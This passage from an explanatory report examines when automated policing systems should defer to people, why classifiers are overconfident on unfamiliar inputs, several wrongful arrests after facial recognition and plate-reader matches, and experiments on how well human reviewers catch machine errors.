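Better software would ease the dilemma considerably. The version the laboratory tested dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a wide range of thresholds, the planned replacement found everyone who was in the test database and returned no false matches for any demographic group. If this holds for poor images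 and millions of faces, a search for a culprit who is not in the database will usually return an empty list, which is the correct result.

### When a system should decline to decide

An empty list is a form of abstention, in which a system makes no decision and passes the case to a person. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived a rule for when to abstain in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, E the loss from a wrong decision and R the loss from handing the case to a person. The loss from deciding automatically is (1 − p) × E on average, and the loss from abstaining is R. The system should therefore abstain when (1 − p) × E is greater than R, or equivalently when p is below 1 − R/E.

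Suppose a camera looks for drivers on the phone, and a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 units and a human review as a loss of 4. The system should decide alone only if it is at least 96% sure. At 99%, the expected loss from a mistake is 1, which is less than the loss from review. At 90%, the expected loss is 10, so a human should review the case. If a mistake leads to an arrest instead of a fine, and so counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the system needs to be at least 99.6% sure.

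Chow's rule requires designers to state how bad a mistake is, a judgment that a threshold of 0.8 alone leaves implicit. This simple version of the rule treats a wrongful fine and a missed offender as equally bad, although a designer can weight them differently. It also gives human review a fixed weight, regardless of who the reviewer is or how tired they are.

The most serious difficulty is estimating the probability p. A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photographs show the same man, because that chance also depends on the size of the database and how often the culprit is in it. Other systems produce a number that looks like a probability, but it can be badly wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

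### Why a model can be sure about something it has never seen

A classifier, software that sorts inputs into categories, typically scores each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If it has only the categories "phone" and "no phone", and none for unfamiliar images, it must still divide the 100 percent between those two when the picture shows a dog in the driver's seat.

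A simple formula shows how a classifier can be nearly certain about a picture unlike any it was trained on. Suppose it measures one feature of the picture, x, and calculates the probability of a phone as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The training pictures all had values between −2 and 2. The formula gives 88% at x = 1 and 98% at x = 2. For a strange picture with x = 10, far outside the training range, it gives more than 99.9999%. Training sets the line between the two categories, and the classifier's confidence rises with distance from that line. An input can be far from the line because it is a very clear case or because it is unlike anything in the training data, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

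Modern neural networks are far more complicated, but many share this weakness. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of network becomes almost completely confident in its predictions as inputs move far enough from the training data in nearly any direction. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data, so the proof does not establish what happens on the road. Experiments still suggest that the problem is real. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, generated patterns that look meaningless to people but that leading networks of the time classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. These patterns were made to fool the networks, however, so the result does not show how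 often such errors occur in ordinary traffic.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to supply the missing warning by flagging inputs that come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training data. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), flags an input when even the top category gets a low probability. This works better than chance because networks are often somewhat less confident about strange inputs, but it misses the strange inputs that they misclassify with high confidence. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or train the network on deliberately odd examples.

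*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared dozens of such methods on common image collections and found that none performed best in every test. Inputs that closely resembled a known category were harder to detect than wildly different ones. This makes cases like Hansen's harder to detect, because an empty hand looks much like a hand holding a phone. Detectors also did worse when they had to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. A traffic camera needs this ability because rain on a windscreen changes the whole picture but not what the driver is doing.

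Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual approach to detecting unfamiliar inputs is mistaken in principle. They argue that a network trained only to separate known categories learns the features useful for that task, and may discard those that would reveal a new kind of object. It may also give high uncertainty for a familiar picture that is blurred and low uncertainty for an unfamiliar one. Collecting more varied examples helps with known gaps, but someone must guess what the next gap will be.

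False alarms also limit these detectors. Researchers often compare them at a setting that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. At that setting, a system that processes a million ordinary pictures a day would send 50,000 of them to reviewers, leaving little time for the strange ones.

Software that writes text can also fail to recognise when it should not answer, which matters for police call assistants. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 language models questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information. The models often answered anyway, and additional training in step-by-step reasoning made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that a more capable system will not necessarily be better at recognising when it should stop.

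### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how sure the software is, while learning to defer also takes into account how good the available person is likely to be. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train the classifier and its deferral rule together in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The software learns from past cases that include both the right answer and a human's decision, and it hands a case to the human when the human is more likely to be right.

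Suppose a phone detector is right about 90% of night-time pictures and reviewers are right about 80%. For pictures of drivers in gloves, the detector is right about 60% and reviewers about 85%. With the 96% requirement from the earlier example, Chow's rule would send both groups of pictures to a person. A deferral system that maximises accuracy would send only the glove pictures and let the detector decide the night-time ones. This would save work and avoid some human errors, but one in ten night-time decisions would be wrong and no person would review them.

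How the software hands a case to a human reviewer also affects the result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an automated system had declined to classify. People did best when they knew the system had deferred but did not see its guess. A police force could easily do the same by hiding the software's suggestion from the reviewer, but it would need to test whether a result from wildlife photographs also applies to judgements about suspects.

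Deferral systems, like other software that learns from examples, are weak on unanticipated cases because they have no record of how humans performed on similar ones. A system may learn that reviewers are good at judging cases involving gloves and still have no basis for predicting how they will handle the first driver who holds an insulin pump to his ear.

All these methods fail more completely when context is missing. The picture of the father's car looks like thousands the system has already processed, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have nothing unusual to flag. The software could report with 99.9% confidence that he was speeding, and be right. Sending the picture to a reviewer anyway would help only if the reviewer could ask the driver why he was speeding, or the driver could tell the reviewer without being asked.

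## What happens when a person tries to correct the machine's mistake?

People wrongly flagged by a system can often prove the mistake with an identity card, a work diary or a video. In the best-documented cases, officers could have checked the proof quickly but detained or charged the person first. Most of the detail comes from lawsuits, lawyers' letters and interviews, which tend to give the accused person's side, though video or police paperwork supports several of the central facts.

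### A driving licence against a "100 percent match"

In the early hours of 17 September 2023, Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, was leaving the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. The fullest account is Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), which Killinger's lawyer filed in federal court and which quotes the arresting officer's body-camera recording. According to the complaint, the first guard to question Killinger called him Mike, asked for identification, read his Nevada driving licence, apologised and backed off. Moments later, other guards surrounded Killinger and handcuffed him.

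When Richard Jager, a Reno police officer, arrived, Killinger said, "Thank God you're here!" The guards told Jager that the software had found a 100% match. Jager compared Killinger's licence with a copy of the barred man's. The faces were similar, but the barred man was five years older and 50 pounds lighter, and his eye colour, signature and address were different. Jager then asked for a records check, which showed that both licences were valid.

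An officer should expect to find two valid licences if there are two men, but Jager inferred that one man had two identities. He phoned his supervisor, who suggested arresting Killinger and checking his fingerprints. Jager replied that he doubted Killinger's story "because their software is pretty cool", and that he had a feeling Killinger knew someone at the state licensing agency. Killinger also had a debit card and a casino loyalty card in his name in his pocket, and more documents in his car. Keyser-Cooper writes that Jager never asked what else Killinger had, and that he would have let Killinger go with a citation, a written charge without an arrest, if Killinger had admitted to being the barred man.

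Futurism reports that he was detained for 12 hours. The jail's fingerprint check proved who he was, but the prosecution continued under his real name. A city prosecutor who could not confirm the match eventually passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. She watched body-camera footage of the barred man and saw that he was not the man who had been arrested. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

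Jager no longer defends the arrest. He testified in January 2026 that it should never have happened, because a face match needs corroboration and he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He also testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. Keyser-Cooper's claim that Jager fabricated evidence, by writing that Killinger had produced conflicting identification, is still an allegation. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* reports that a federal judge has given Jager immunity for the arrest but not for the fabrication claim. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false, while a former guard swore that the share was closer to half.

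### The right car and the wrong thief

The machine made no mistake in Chrisanna Elser's case. On 22 September 2025, somebody stole a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, a small town in Colorado. Number-plate cameras made by Flock had recorded Elser's truck in the town around noon that day. She had been visiting her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the theft.

Five days later Sergeant Jamie Milliman came to Elser's door with a court summons. The Colorado Sun (2025) viewed her doorbell camera's recording of the conversation. "One hundred percent. No doubt," Milliman told her. He said he also had a video of the thief from the victim's doorbell, but he refused to show it to her. Elser offered him footage from her truck's cameras. He said she could bring it to court, and that he would not give her "any courtesy" if she was going to deny the theft. 404 Media, which obtained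 the body-camera footage, reports in *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman* that he yelled at her when she told him in a later phone call that she had evidence.

Elser rang the police chief every day for a week without success. She then sent him a file that included the truck's video and GPS records, her phone's location history, and the tailor's camera images of her arriving and leaving. On 15 October, 18 days after the visit, he voided the summons and complimented her on her evidence ("nicely done btw"). She told The Colorado Sun that nobody at the department had explained the error or apologised. The chief declined to comment on the case, and Milliman did not reply to the newspaper.

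The plate reader could establish only that Elser's truck had passed through Bow Mar. Milliman used it to decide who had taken the package, though the doorbell video was much better evidence of that. Elser later saw the video online and noticed that the thief ran off without getting into a truck. She could clear herself because her truck's cameras record its trips and her phone logs its location. Someone with an older car and no smartphone might have had to wait for the court date in December.

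### Two police forces and one suspect

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026. Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and the national database's software had matched his photograph to a suspect on CCTV. The database held his photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

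Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury offered proof of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. The officers at his door were from Hampshire and were making the arrest for Thames Valley, so they may have had no way to check his alibi against a case file they had not compiled. He then waited in a cell for Thames Valley officers to question him, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. By his account, these officers told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had looked at the footage and his picture. Police released him at 2 a.m., after nearly ten hours.

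Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but deny that the arrest was unlawful. They say the investigating officers judged by eye that Choudhury matched the man on CCTV. Choudhury says the man looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no beard. The police also told him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the officers judged for themselves.

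In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists warning signs that he believes officers ignored: the distance to the burglary, his client's clean record and the age of the database photograph, which police had taken more than four years before the crime. These signs gave investigators good reason to check where Choudhury had been before they sent anyone to his home, although they did not prove his innocence, since burglars can travel and people's appearance changes with age.

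### One match, three counties and six months in jail

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents Williams, describes what followed in a letter to Montgomery County police and attaches some of the police paperwork (ACLU, 2026).

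One detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that he would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried it out. Another detective applied for the arrest warrant, writing that the bank's investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect", that she had a 2017 arrest in Oklahoma for writing bad cheques, and that he had confirmed the match by comparing photographs. He did not mention the face search, so the magistrate had no reason to ask how reliable it was.

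The bank gave her name to police in two more counties. According to Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, the bank told police there only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the Montgomery County case. An unchecked face match would have looked to those detectives like another police force's finding.

In June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identification and found the warrant. She spent about three weeks in jail there and three months in jail in Montgomery County, in a state she had never visited. Her lawyer had several alibi witnesses ready when prosecutors dropped the case in October. The other two counties still had charges against her, so she spent another two months in a different jail until prosecutors dropped those as well.

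Williams had been at home with her family at Christmas 2019, and her Facebook posts recorded her location. The detectives had a record showing that she worked in Oklahoma. No officer appears to have questioned her before the warrant went out, and the guards and jailers she met afterwards had no power to withdraw it. The email and the warrant application are police documents, so they are strong evidence for what they contain. Her lawyers conclude from the file that nobody investigated further. It is unclear whether prosecutors dropped the charges because of her alibi.

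### An alert that reviewers had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software flagged a crisp packet as a gun in camera footage from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was holding the packet while waiting outside after football practice. The school system's safety staff looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert.

The principal did not realise that they had cancelled the alert, so she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived and pointed guns at Allen before he had any chance to explain. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, then let him go when they found no weapon.

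Omnilert maintained that its system had worked as intended, because it is designed to send images to people for checking. That is a fair defence of the software, but not of the wider process, in which an alert could reach the police without the reviewers' verdict.

### A birth certificate against a phone app

Jager chose to trust a match over a document, or at most followed local custom. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the US House Homeland Security Committee, has alleged that policy allows federal immigration officers to do the same. They use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs someone's face, compares it with government photographs and returns a name and immigration details. In October 2025 Thompson said that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told him and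 his colleagues that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is a foreigner.

Thompson's account of what officials said is second-hand, and he did not produce a written instruction. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, was still using the app in early 2026. It defended the app as lawful and said it works at a deliberately high matching threshold. But a high threshold does not determine what an officer should do when a match and a document disagree.

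Officers have reason not to treat a birth certificate as conclusive, since it has no photograph to show that the person holding it is the person it names. But they can address this doubt by checking the certificate against official records or asking for something with a photograph. If Thompson's account is accurate, officers could skip those checks and would not have to consider any document from a citizen whom the app had misidentified.

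### Unavailable, unheard or discounted

In all five encounters, proof of the mistake already existed when police acted.

| Person | Proof of the mistake | What happened to it at first | What ended the case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killinger | Valid licence, other cards | The officer examined the licence and explained it away | Fingerprints, then a detective's review | About 12 hours in custody; longer for the charge |
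| Elser | Video and GPS from her truck | The officer declined to look | A file she sent to the police chief | 18 days |
| Choudhury | Proof of work meetings | The arresting officers heard of it and took him in anyway | The investigating officers saw him | Nearly 10 hours |
| Williams | Family, posts and a job in Oklahoma | Nobody asked | Prosecutors dropped the charges | About six months |
| Allen | Reviewers' cancellation | The principal was unaware of it | A search | The length of the stop |

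The first condition for a process that can be reasoned with is that somebody can notice when a case is unusual. Both processes met this condition. Jager kept calling the situation "super weird", and the Maryland detective put his doubts in writing. But neither process required an officer with doubts to stop, so the arrests went ahead.

The processes failed most often at taking in an explanation and letting it change the outcome. Milliman would not look at Elser's videos. Choudhury could speak freely, but to officers acting for another force. A separate problem was that the people who could cancel a summons or a warrant were usually somewhere else, and the accused person had to reach them from a cell or through a switchboard. Elser also says she never received any reasons.

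Denying the accusation also made things worse. Killinger went to jail instead of getting a citation because he insisted on his real name, and Elser lost whatever courtesy Milliman had planned to show her. An officer learns little from a denial, since guilty people deny accusations too. Police hear false alibis all the time and would release many guilty people if they believed every one. That is a reason to check alibis, and these would have been easy to check. Jager could have asked the casino whether Killinger was a regular customer, and Milliman could have compared the doorbell video with the woman in front of him.

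Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, told police that he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's. Police countered his alibi with a face match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). A match is weak evidence against an alibi, because an innocent lookalike would also match, wherever he was that day. Phone records or a witness could have helped show whether Dillon was at the McDonald's.

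Sometimes the person's appearance alone contradicted the match. Yu and Wessler note that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and that Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In at least seven American cases, they write, a witness had picked the person out of a photo line-up that police built around a face match. The witness appeared to confirm the match, but the software had chosen the face that the witness saw.

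### Wrong alerts that ended without an arrest

These encounters became known because they went badly, so they do not show how often officers listen. Police say that every incorrect alert in Western Australia's live facial recognition trial ended in a conversation, not an arrest. Eurasia Review reports that under the force's written policy, a live alert alone was not grounds for arrest. Reno police, by contrast, had no policy on face matches and customarily accepted them. The policy may explain part of the difference, although the only account of the Western Australian conversations comes from the police.

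Live matches are also easier to correct than matches from stored photographs. In a live match, the officer needs to know whether the person stopped is the one on the watchlist, and an identity card can often settle that on the spot. After a search of stored photographs, the officer needs to know whether the person was at a particular place weeks or years ago, which an identity card can't show. Williams's identification was genuine, but showing it led to her arrest because the warrant was in her name. Killinger's arrest is troubling partly because identification can often settle a case like his, and he had the right document with him.

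A misread number plate should be even easier to correct, since an officer can compare the plate with the alert before acting. In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread the plate of an SUV, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby was in the back. The officers realised the error and removed the handcuffs several minutes later, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). A force that counted only wrongful arrests would leave out both this stop and Allen's.

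### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

American police are known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after false face matches, according to the latest count, in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (10 June 2026). In April, Yu and Wessler had named 14, including Killinger, Dillon, Kimberlee Williams and Robert Williams, whose case led Detroit to tighten its rules. The arrests on their list took place from 2019 to 2025, with one to three each year.

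Other counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, includes Francisco Arteaga, who is not among the 14. It describes him as misidentified and wrongly detained for four years in New Jersey. Anyone compiling a count has to decide how much the face match contributed to an arrest and how sure they must be that it was wrong.

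None of these figures is a rate, because a rate needs a complete count of mistakes and a total to divide it by. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 arrests based on face searches, but 0.001% of 1.5 million. The United States has no national total of such arrests. Miami police made 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised by the AI Incident Database. Calculating a rate even for Miami would require knowing how many of those arrests were of the wrong person.

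The count of mistakes is probably too low. Fewer than 7% of defendants in Miami learned that police had used facial recognition, and people who never learn of a face match cannot blame it for their arrest. Williams's case became widely known nearly five years after her arrest. Jager has said that Reno police often made arrests on face matches, but the ACLU's list has only one name from Reno. A mistake is more likely to come to light when the person arrested has a strong alibi and a determined lawyer than when they were at home alone and pleaded guilty to avoid a trial.

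Britain has no comparable list. Wilding and Booth report that South Wales Police paid damages in January 2026 to a Black man whom officers had held for 13 hours after a face match. A full count would be hard to compile because forces have not reliably recorded their searches. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, inspectors found that people could become suspects without any documented reason, and that some officers had treated the software's scores as entirely accurate and made no further enquiries.

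## How often do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's errors but miss many. How many they catch depends mostly on how hard the comparison is and whether they have information the software lacks. Most measurements come from face-matching experiments, usually with volunteers. Observations of police at work are scarcer and harder to interpret, because outside a laboratory it is often unclear which rejected matches were wrong.

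### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Richard Jager seems to have shown it in Reno when he explained away a valid driving licence because he trusted the casino's software. Psychologists call this an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to notice something because the system raised no alert, as when an officer stops watching the crowd and waits for the camera to pick people out. *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports that researchers have documented automation bias mainly in aviation and health care.

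A reviewer can also approve a false match without any bias, because the two faces look alike. If a force warns its reviewers not to trust the software, that may help those who defer to it, but it won't help a reviewer who looks carefully and still can't tell two strangers apart.

### Forty wrong matches in a thousand

Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 40 are wrong, and police stop everyone whose match a reviewer approves. If the reviewer catches half the errors, police make 20 wrongful stops. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, they make 4. But a reviewer who is quicker to reject matches usually rejects more correct ones too. The table assumes that a lenient reviewer rejects 5% of the 960 correct matches and a strict reviewer rejects 20%.

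| Reviewer | Wrongful stops left | Correct matches rejected | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Lenient: catches half the errors | 20 | 48 | 93.2% |
| Strict: catches nine in ten | 4 | 192 | 80.4% |

The strict reviewer prevents 16 more wrongful stops than the lenient one but rejects 144 more correct matches, or nine for each additional wrongful stop prevented. Nine may be too many if the stop is a short conversation, but not if armed officers carry it out.

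A reviewer who approves everything is right 96% of the time but prevents no wrongful stops. Many experiments report only people's overall accuracy, so a high score does not necessarily mean people caught the machine's errors.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants checked whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when only one pair in ten did. Later work found the same effect among professionals.

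Guessing "same" for a doubtful pair is partly a sensible use of experience. If nine in ten earlier pairs have shown the same person, someone who guesses this way will be right more often overall. But the habit harms only the few people whom the software has matched wrongly.

About one in 200 live facial recognition alerts in London in 2024–25 was false, far fewer than one in ten. An officer who checked 20 alerts a week would see a false one roughly every ten weeks. The laboratory experiments can't establish how often London officers miss false alerts, but they give no reason to expect officers to become more vigilant as errors become rarer.

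The effect may be reversed when the system searches stored photographs. Most, and sometimes all, of the faces on a candidate list belong to the wrong people, so correct matches are rare. An operator who has looked through many useless lists may come to expect no match and overlook the right face. An investigator may respond differently to the single name the operator passes on, because a colleague has already approved it.

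People get worse at spotting mismatches during long sessions and under time pressure, according to research reviewed by Fysh and Bindemann (2018) in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*. They also note error rates of up to 20% with high-quality photographs in even lighting and similar poses, which CCTV rarely provides.

### Passport officers and specialist examiners

Practice at matching faces does not seem to help much. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On tests with pairs of photographs, they did no better than students or the general population.

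The following year, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a task much closer to a police face search. An earlier version of the Cognitec software that searches the UK's national police database compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million Australian passport pictures and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was not in the list.

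A first group of 36 students got 45% of the lists right for adults and 39% for children, whose faces change faster. The researchers then compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who used the software every day and seven specialist facial examiners. Everybody had 18 seconds per list. The untrained people got 47.6% of the lists right, the passport officers 48.1% and the examiners 69.1%. The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day at work and had been in the job for eight years on average, but those who had served longer did no better.

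Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the officers found some of the applicants and that person would have caught no fraud. It still shows that the officers' low accuracy made them a weak check on the software.

The lists were hard because an adult applicant's two photographs were nearly ten years apart on average, and because the software had picked the other faces from a huge collection for their resemblance to the applicant. Searching a larger database turns up closer lookalikes, which makes the human reviewer's job harder. Police face both difficulties whenever they compare a recent CCTV image with old custody photographs.

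The examiners did better because they chose fewer wrong faces, which is the skill that matters to an innocent person on a candidate list. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else. But there were only seven examiners, they still got nearly a third of the lists wrong, and the experiment cannot show whether training made them better or whether people who were already good at recognizing faces had ended up in the job. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, which suggests that individual ability matters at least as much as time in the job.

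The software in this experiment is more than ten years old, but the human results are probably less outdated. Later experiments have used better software and easier tasks, but people still made many mistakes.

### What happens when people see the algorithm's answer

White and colleagues measured how well people compare faces, but not how much the software's verdict influences them, because participants saw the list in random order and were shown no verdict on any face. In practice, a reviewer usually knows that the system has reported a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult face pairs, six of which showed the same person. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels. For the others, each pair was labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers said the label came from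 a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were wrong as often as they were right.

| Label on the pair | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The gap between 17% and 25% is unlikely to be due to chance. The volunteers gave as much weight to a human's label as to a computer's, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. If detectives respond the same way, one who hears that a colleague has confirmed a match may be swayed about as much as one who hears it from a computer.

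Howard and colleagues also examined how the labels influenced people's answers. Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar effect and suspected that labels drew people's attention away from the faces. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell matching faces from different ones. The criterion is how similar two faces must look before the person calls them a match. Distraction should reduce sensitivity, but the labels had no clear effect on it. Instead, they shifted the criterion, so people who saw "same person" needed less resemblance to call two faces a match.

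At the volunteers' error rates, about eight of the 40 wrong matches in the earlier example would lead to wrongful stops if reviewers saw no label, and about ten would if they saw the label "same person". Most of those errors come from the difficulty of the faces and only a few from deference to the label. With or without the label, reviewers would also reject more than a quarter of the 960 correct matches. The researchers chose especially hard pairs, so easier pairs would produce fewer errors of both kinds. They also gave the volunteers no reason to think the labels were reliable. Police officers who have seen a system be right a hundred times may rely on it much more.

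Reviewers seem to rely on the system more when they can see less of a face. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. A blurred or half-hidden face in a CCTV still might have the same effect, and software is also more likely to be wrong about such images.

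### When the software is better than the reviewer

Face-matching software has improved so much since 2015 that it is now more accurate than most people on good photographs. In recent experiments, ordinary people have therefore overseen a machine more accurate than they are, and their final decisions have usually been worse than the machine's own.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge pairs of faces, first alone and then with answers from a system that was right 95% of the time. The researchers told them this figure in advance. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the 95% they would have achieved by copying every answer. They overturned some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. A few people reached 100%, so it is possible to use the system's answers and still correct its errors.

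People who trusted the system improved more than those who did not. The system made only two errors in the 40 pairs each person judged with its help, so the score mostly reflects how often people accepted correct answers. Police employ reviewers to catch the errors, so this result does not show that police reviewers should trust their software more.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person answered before and after seeing the system's answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, while people were right 65.3% of the time at first and 78.9% after seeing its answer. But when the system was wrong, seeing its answer made people less accurate. In 138 of 774 such cases, people changed a correct answer to the system's wrong one.

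When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had first been guessing, but in only 6.7% of those where they had felt certain. More time pressure led people to follow the system more often but did not significantly increase their acceptance of its errors. With only two errors per person at each speed, however, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. It probably also exaggerated the switching, because people could not look at the faces again once the system's answer appeared, whereas an officer in a control room usually can.

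Mueller and colleagues tested whether the form of the software's answer matters. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people. Some participants saw only "match" or "mismatch" from the software, while others saw a similarity score with an explanation of the threshold. Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", and their confidence rose as much for pairs near the threshold as for pairs far above it. Those who saw the score changed their minds less when it was near the threshold.

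The researchers recommend showing reviewers the score, and on this evidence they are probably right. But the software in their experiment made no errors, so they could not test whether a score helps people catch them. A score can also mislead an officer who mistakes it for a probability.

### Do explanations help?

Selten and colleagues tested whether reviewers would catch more errors if the software explained its recommendations. In their study, 124 Dutch police officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two places from which to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offender's escape routes and recommended a place. Its advice agreed with the officer's own professional judgement only some of the time. Some officers also saw a short explanation, in everyday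 language, of why the system recommended one place over the other.

The officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with what they already thought. Explanations made no difference to their trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that the officers showed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports what one already believes, rather than automation bias. They welcome the possibility that officers may resist faulty advice, but caution that a fair system may also fail to correct an officer's prejudices.

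This seems to contradict the face-matching experiments, where people changed their answers to agree with the machine. Confidence may explain the difference. An officer with years on the street has a firm opinion about where a burglar will run, but few people are sure whether two similar faces belong to the same stranger. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern within a single task, where people deferred to the machine mostly when they were guessing. An officer may therefore accept a face match and ignore a crime forecast on the same shift. The worst case is probably an error that agrees with the officer's existing suspicion, because neither the software nor instinct gives the officer a reason to stop.

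The Dutch experiment used written scenarios and a single kind of advice. It measured whether officers followed advice they disagreed with, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad. A later study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), came closer to testing that. It compared text, pictures and a combination of both as explanations of a predictive policing system, which forecasts crime. The participants were retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations increased the former officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and none of the explanations led either group to place an appropriate level of trust in the system.

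Two of the researchers behind the Dutch experiment have since moved away from treating trust as the goal. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) write about "appropriate reliance", which means neither stubbornly rejecting the system's recommendations nor complacently accepting them. If an explanation makes officers trust the system more without helping them judge its recommendations, they become more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

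### What officers did with 42 alerts in London

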